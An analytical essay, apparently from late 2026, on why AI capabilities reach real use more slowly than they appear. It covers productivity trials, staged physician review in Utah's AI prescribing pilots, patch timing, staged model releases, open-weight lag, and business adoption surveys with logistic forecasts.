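In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), but they believed AI had made them faster. The trial is now mainly useful as a record of the effect of early-2025 tools and as evidence that self-reported speedups can be unreliable.

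In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) instead estimated in February that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The intervals ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the first group, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second, so neither result rules out no effect.

Both estimates are probably too low because many developers had come to rely on AI so much that they wouldn't do the tasks without it (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). METR thought developers were probably getting a bigger boost from AI than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

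Survey estimates are much larger. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents' median estimate of the change in their speed was threefold, but only 1.4 to 2 times for the change in the value of their work. METR's staff, who knew that people's beliefs had earlier differed from measurements, gave lower estimates of value than any other group.

The trials timed tasks and the surveys covered work in general, so neither measures the time from a customer's request to a finished product. Suppose a software change takes four weeks, with one week of active work and three weeks of waiting for reviews, decisions and replies. If AI makes the active work three times as fast, the developer could accurately report a threefold speed-up, but the customer would still wait about 3.3 weeks, a saving of 17%.

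### A schedule measured in patients

Sometimes a regulator decides how much human review an AI system needs. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes acne treatments. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a person.

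The first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks. To move on, Nolla also needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If it also has to fill each stage with patients:

length of stage = the longer of (minimum weeks) and (patients needed ÷ patients per week)

The table assumes steady demand from 5 October 2026, and that the state approves each move immediately.

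| New patients per week | First stage | Second stage | Third stage begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 weeks | 80 weeks | September 2028 |
| 10 | 10 weeks | 40 weeks | September 2027 |
| 25 | 4 weeks | 16 weeks | February 2027 |
| 50 or more | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | December 2026 |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants the state's permission for twelve months from the day the product reaches customers. At five patients a week, the permission would expire before the third stage unless the state extended it. A faster model would not change any of these dates, but advertising that brought in more patients each week might.

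Counting patients makes sense because they provide the evidence of safety. If none of *n* patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The state would learn very little from a year with only 20 patients.

Utah's earlier pilots suggest that the first stage can take months. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic's AI could renew certain existing prescriptions (Deseret News, 2026). On 21 April a physician was still checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had just asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, partly because physicians were still checking every renewal.

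The Utah Department of Commerce requires another company, Legion, to have its first 250 requests checked in advance, with over 98% agreement, and its next 1,000 checked afterward, with over 99% agreement. Legion needs two and a half times as many cases as Nolla before checks drop to occasional samples, so with equal demand it could take much longer to get there.

### Patching against faster attackers

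Slow human responses are more dangerous when someone else can act in the meantime. In October 2026, researchers revealed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Details leaked before the planned announcement, and PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*).

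*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October and that mass activity began soon after the fixes appeared. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that by 28 October attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and entered a network linked to the US government.

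A server is exposed from the first attack until its owner installs the fix. An owner who updated on 21 October had been exposed for four days. One who updates weekly could have been exposed for up to 11 days, and one who updates monthly for about five weeks. If AI helped attackers start two days earlier, the four-day exposure would grow by half, but the five-week exposure would grow by only about 6%.

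AI can also help people find flaws and write fixes sooner, but a fix protects a server only after someone installs it. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and their owners may have to update other software first. Automatic updates remove the wait for approval but can break a site that nobody has tested with the new version. Owners can also respond quickly by restricting access while engineers work.

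### Will people delegate the reviewing?

If people insist on checking everything, their working hours will limit how much AI output anyone can use. arXiv's queue and the Utah medical board's reaction support this view. Legal responsibility gives companies another reason to keep people involved. Under Nolla's agreement, for example, the company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm its AI causes, so it might keep more physicians checking prescriptions than the state requires.

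The opposing view is that these delays come from choices that people will change. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has let its volunteers' available time determine how much science enters the record. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani) describes software that works through a whole backlog of tasks, with people stepping in only when something fails. Programming tools already include automated code review, experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance, and Utah's pilot programs switch from reviewing every case to reviewing a sample once the AI has a good record.

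Delegation seems likely to spread fastest in programming, where tests catch many mistakes and a developer can often undo the rest. A rise in automatic approval shows that people are willing to check less, but it doesn't show that the work stays good. An AI reviewer that uses the same model as the agent may miss the same mistakes.

People can't keep checking the same share of a growing output without more staff or quicker checks. If output grows 40% a year, as arXiv's submissions have, and reviewers' capacity stays the same, the share they can check halves about every two years. Forecasters who assume that a person approves every job will therefore probably come to underestimate how quickly work gets done, at least where mistakes do little harm.

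Reviewing only a sample of an AI's work takes less time, but faults can last longer before anyone notices them. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician checks a random 100. If a fault affects 1% of prescriptions and the physician always recognises it, the monthly sample has a 63% chance of catching it. If the fault affects one prescription in a thousand, catching it would take more than ten months on average, unless a patient reported a side effect first.

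## Release delays and uneven adoption

Companies release new AI in stages, and customers adopt it at very different speeds, so a capability can exist for months or years before most people use it. Different dates can mark when a developer finishes training a model, when the developer's staff start using it, when a few outsiders get access, when anyone can buy it, and when its use becomes common.

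### Five dates for one capability

The table shows these dates for two releases in 2026. Mythos-class models are Anthropic's most capable, and Dots are OpenAI's always-on personal agents.

| Date | Mythos-class models | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Training finished | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| First internal use | 24 February | undisclosed |
| Limited release | 7 April | 29 September |
| General release | 9 June, with safeguards | 2 December |
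| Common use | no date yet | no date yet |

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. Since this version was an early one, internal use apparently began before training finished. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic therefore released it only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

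On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to everyone. This was 105 days after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally. For the first 42 days only Anthropic had access to Mythos Preview, and for the other 63 only Anthropic and its partners did. But Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went only to the existing partners, with no clear timeline for wider access, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By 9 November, according to Anthropic, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos 5's successor.

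Different capabilities of the same model can become generally available on different dates. By September, Anthropic let every Fable user search source code for vulnerabilities, but it still let only vetted users get help exploiting them.

OpenAI began rolling out Dots to its Pro and Business Premium plans on 29 September (OpenAI, 2026, *ChatGPT release notes*). Pro starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Dots needed a lot of compute and that a limited release would help the company learn how people used them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). By 20 November, OpenAI was testing Dots with some subscribers to its $20 Plus plan (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*). All Plus subscribers became eligible on 2 December, 64 days after the launch, which OpenAI attributed to more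 efficient models.

### Will companies keep models to themselves for longer?

Developers typically use their best models internally for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that developers may never release a given model. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers clearly addressed what would happen to models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One suggested that a company would use its best model to train cheaper ones and sell those.

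But developers have a financial incentive to release models quickly. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. This argument is weaker if a model becomes more valuable for doing research than as a product.

The same release delay will leave the public further behind if AI progress speeds up. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a 105-day delay leaves the public about 4 points behind. At twice that pace, it would leave them about 8 points behind. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap concentrates power and makes it harder for society to understand AI and react in time.

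### Why the delay differs

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation GovAI, examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies made 11% of these available later in the European Union than in the United States, or withheld them from the EU. The equivalent figure for the United Kingdom was 7%. Meta's rates were about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Of the 68 delays and non-releases, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Another nine had other causes, such as a shortage of compute or limited language support.

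Most of these delays didn't keep Europeans from the best model. The UK never waited for the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though software developers there could use the model immediately.

GovAI found no delays to public releases in Europe during the first five months of 2026, although some models went only to selected organisations. US export controls then became the larger obstacle, leading Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos after their launch, though it later restored access. A forecast that treats general release as permanent would miss such an interruption.

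New AI products don't always reach the United States first. OpenAI launched its cheaper ChatGPT Go plan in India in August 2025 and brought it to American customers later, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Go, ad tests*. But in May 2026, OpenAI released tools for managing personal finances only to Pro subscribers in the United States, iAfrica reported. Americans on free accounts began to get them on 2 October, almost five months later.

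The delay can also depend on a customer's sector. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist could have run into them on most requests. A bank could use nearly all of the model's abilities on the day of release, while a drug company had to wait for special access.

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview warns that the model's output quality varies by language, so the same release can make a job possible in English before it does in other languages.

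### How soon open-weight models catch up

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and anyone with suitable chips can run it without depending on the developer's prices, safeguards or list of supported countries. A company can therefore control access to an ability for roughly as long as open-weight models take to match its closed model.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. It counts an open model as caught up once there is at least a 5% chance that it is better than the closed one. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores is 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, so the six-month figure looks more realistic.

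The lag is longer on private tests, whose questions developers have had less chance to train on. *How far behind are open models?* compares when open and closed models first passed a series of scores on these tests and estimates a lag of 8 to 10 months, though some of the tests it counts as private are partly public.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's open model R1, released in January 2025. By August 2026, they judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow fast.

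If a lag of 4 to 10 months also applied to hacking ability, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August 2026 and February 2027. Anthropic's list of approved partners would then no longer determine who had that ability.

### What adoption figures count as use

Published estimates of how many companies use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The lowest estimate comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares that estimate with payment data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

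| Source | Share using AI | Who it covers | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 24.6%, September–October 2026 | US businesses with employees | Any business function in the last two weeks |
| Ramp | 55.9%, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's data | Paying for an AI product that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69%, early 2026 | US, UK, German and Australian firms | The firm actively uses AI |
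| McKinsey | Nearly 90%, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | The organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |

The Census figure is the best guide to the typical American business. Ramp's customers may be unusually keen on new technology, and over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes what appears to be Ramp's figure as more than half of "all businesses".

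AI adoption differs greatly by company size. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages six Census surveys up to October 2026 and reports that 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine.

Being in health care makes little difference to whether a business uses AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* uses the Census data to show that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses use AI, slightly more than the national average. But a clinic that uses AI to write appointment reminders counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients.

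The wording of the survey question also affects the measured adoption rate. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) explains that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau asked about any business function. At recent growth rates, a real increase in adoption of that size would take about 16 months. In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, and this change could disrupt the series again.

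### The S-shaped curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

share using it = *L* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>)

*L* is the highest share that will ever use the technology, *t*<sub>0</sub> is the date when use reaches half of *L*, and *k* is the growth rate. Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

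ln[share / (*L* − share)] = *k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)

The left side is −ln 9 when use is at 10% of its ceiling and +ln 9 when it is at 90%. Use therefore takes 2 ln 9/*k*, or about 4.39/*k*, years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

Two Census readings are enough for a rough estimate of *k*. The share of all US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If every business will eventually use AI, *k* is about 0.50 a year. The older, narrower question also gives about 0.5, which lends the estimate some support, although the adoption levels from the two questions aren't comparable.

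The table shows what happens if each reading is wrong by one percentage point, or if only half of businesses will ever use AI. These errors are illustrations, not the Bureau's margins of error.

| Assumption | *k* per year | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Half of businesses use AI | Use reaches 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings are exact | 0.50 | 8.7 | December 2028 | May 2033 |
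| True rise was 18.3% to 23.6% | 0.36 | 12.1 | December 2029 | January 2036 |
| True rise was 16.3% to 25.6% | 0.65 | 6.8 | May 2028 | October 2031 |
| Only half will ever use AI | 0.69 | 6.4 | never | January 2030 |

Small errors in early data can move the later dates by more than four years. Forecasters also can't yet tell from the data where the ceiling is, because curves with different ceilings look alike until growth starts to slow.

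A curve fitted to an even shorter run of data can slope the wrong way. In summer 2025, the Census figure for AI use at large companies seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%, and a widely shared chart presented this as a downward trend. A logistic curve fitted to those weeks would have had a negative growth rate. Under the broader question, use at large companies later rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

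### Do organisations set the speed?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. They distinguish inventing AI methods, building products, getting people to use the products, and adapting organisations and laws to them. They expect the last step to be slow because companies have to reorganise work, retrain people and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Their main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their buildings and production lines. In risky work such as medicine, the need to prove that a system is safe slows adoption further.

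Consumers have adopted AI much faster than this. In one study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more to try, and that most people used AI so little that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

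Newer evidence partly supports them. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. But executives may be poor judges of AI's effects, and they answered before most of the models of 2026 existed.

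People can become heavy users of AI much sooner when their work suits it. Programmers who use Claude Code average 20 hours a week with it, over 13 times the executives' figure, though this group is self-selected.

Prices are also falling quickly. Mythos Preview cost more than $100 per million output tokens in April, Fable 5 cost $50 in June, and Fable 5.2 cost $40 in November. Lower prices help customers held back by cost, as Dots' move to a $20 plan shows, but they don't determine who is liable when an AI makes a mistake.

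The comparison with electricity is also imperfect because AI can do some of the work of adapting a company to use it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 finished a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start, and Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use among younger firms.

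Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore seems strongest for hospitals, governments and large companies whose delays come from rules and responsibilities, and is much weaker for software and for individuals working alone. A forecast with a single diffusion rate for the whole economy will probably underestimate the speed of adoption in software and among individuals, and overestimate it in those institutions.

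### "AI can do this job by year X"

A prediction that AI would be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems by May 2026 would have been right about the capability, since Mythos Preview could do so by April. But only Anthropic and its partners could use the model, so the prediction would have been wrong as a forecast of what most security firms could buy.

Cost can separate the dates in the same way. An AI that does a job well but costs eight times as much as a person matches the person's cost in three years if its price halves every year, or in a little over 15 months if its price falls fivefold every year.

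When the law bars AI from a job, better or cheaper models may have no effect on when AI takes it over. If only a licensed accountant is allowed to sign a company's accounts, AI could do all the preparation without replacing the accountant. A forecast of when AI will replace accountants therefore also needs to include an estimate of when the law will change.

Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion through careful wording. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The question therefore includes cost but leaves out law and custom. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone concerns only a leading AI company's own programming, so it could be reached before anyone outside that company has access to the system.

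A forecasting question about deployment has to specify the place, the price, who must have access and how much use counts as deployment. "Half of US businesses will use AI for most of their bookkeeping" is much easier to check than "AI will do bookkeeping".

A forecaster can give separate dates for a capability and its use. Suppose an AI can do bookkeeping by January 2028, goes on general sale in May, and soon reaches 5% of businesses. If adoption follows a logistic curve with growth rate *k* per year and eventually reaches every business, going from 5% to 50% takes ln 19/*k*, or about 2.94/*k*, years. Half of businesses would use it by spring 2034 if *k* is 0.5, or by spring 2030 if *k* is 1.5.

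Forecasts can also give separate probabilities for capability and adoption. If there is a 60% chance that AI can do the work by 2029, and a 30% chance that, if it can, half of businesses will use it by 2031, the chance of both is 18%. Evidence that businesses are slow to adopt AI should lower the 30%, but it is little reason to change the 60%.
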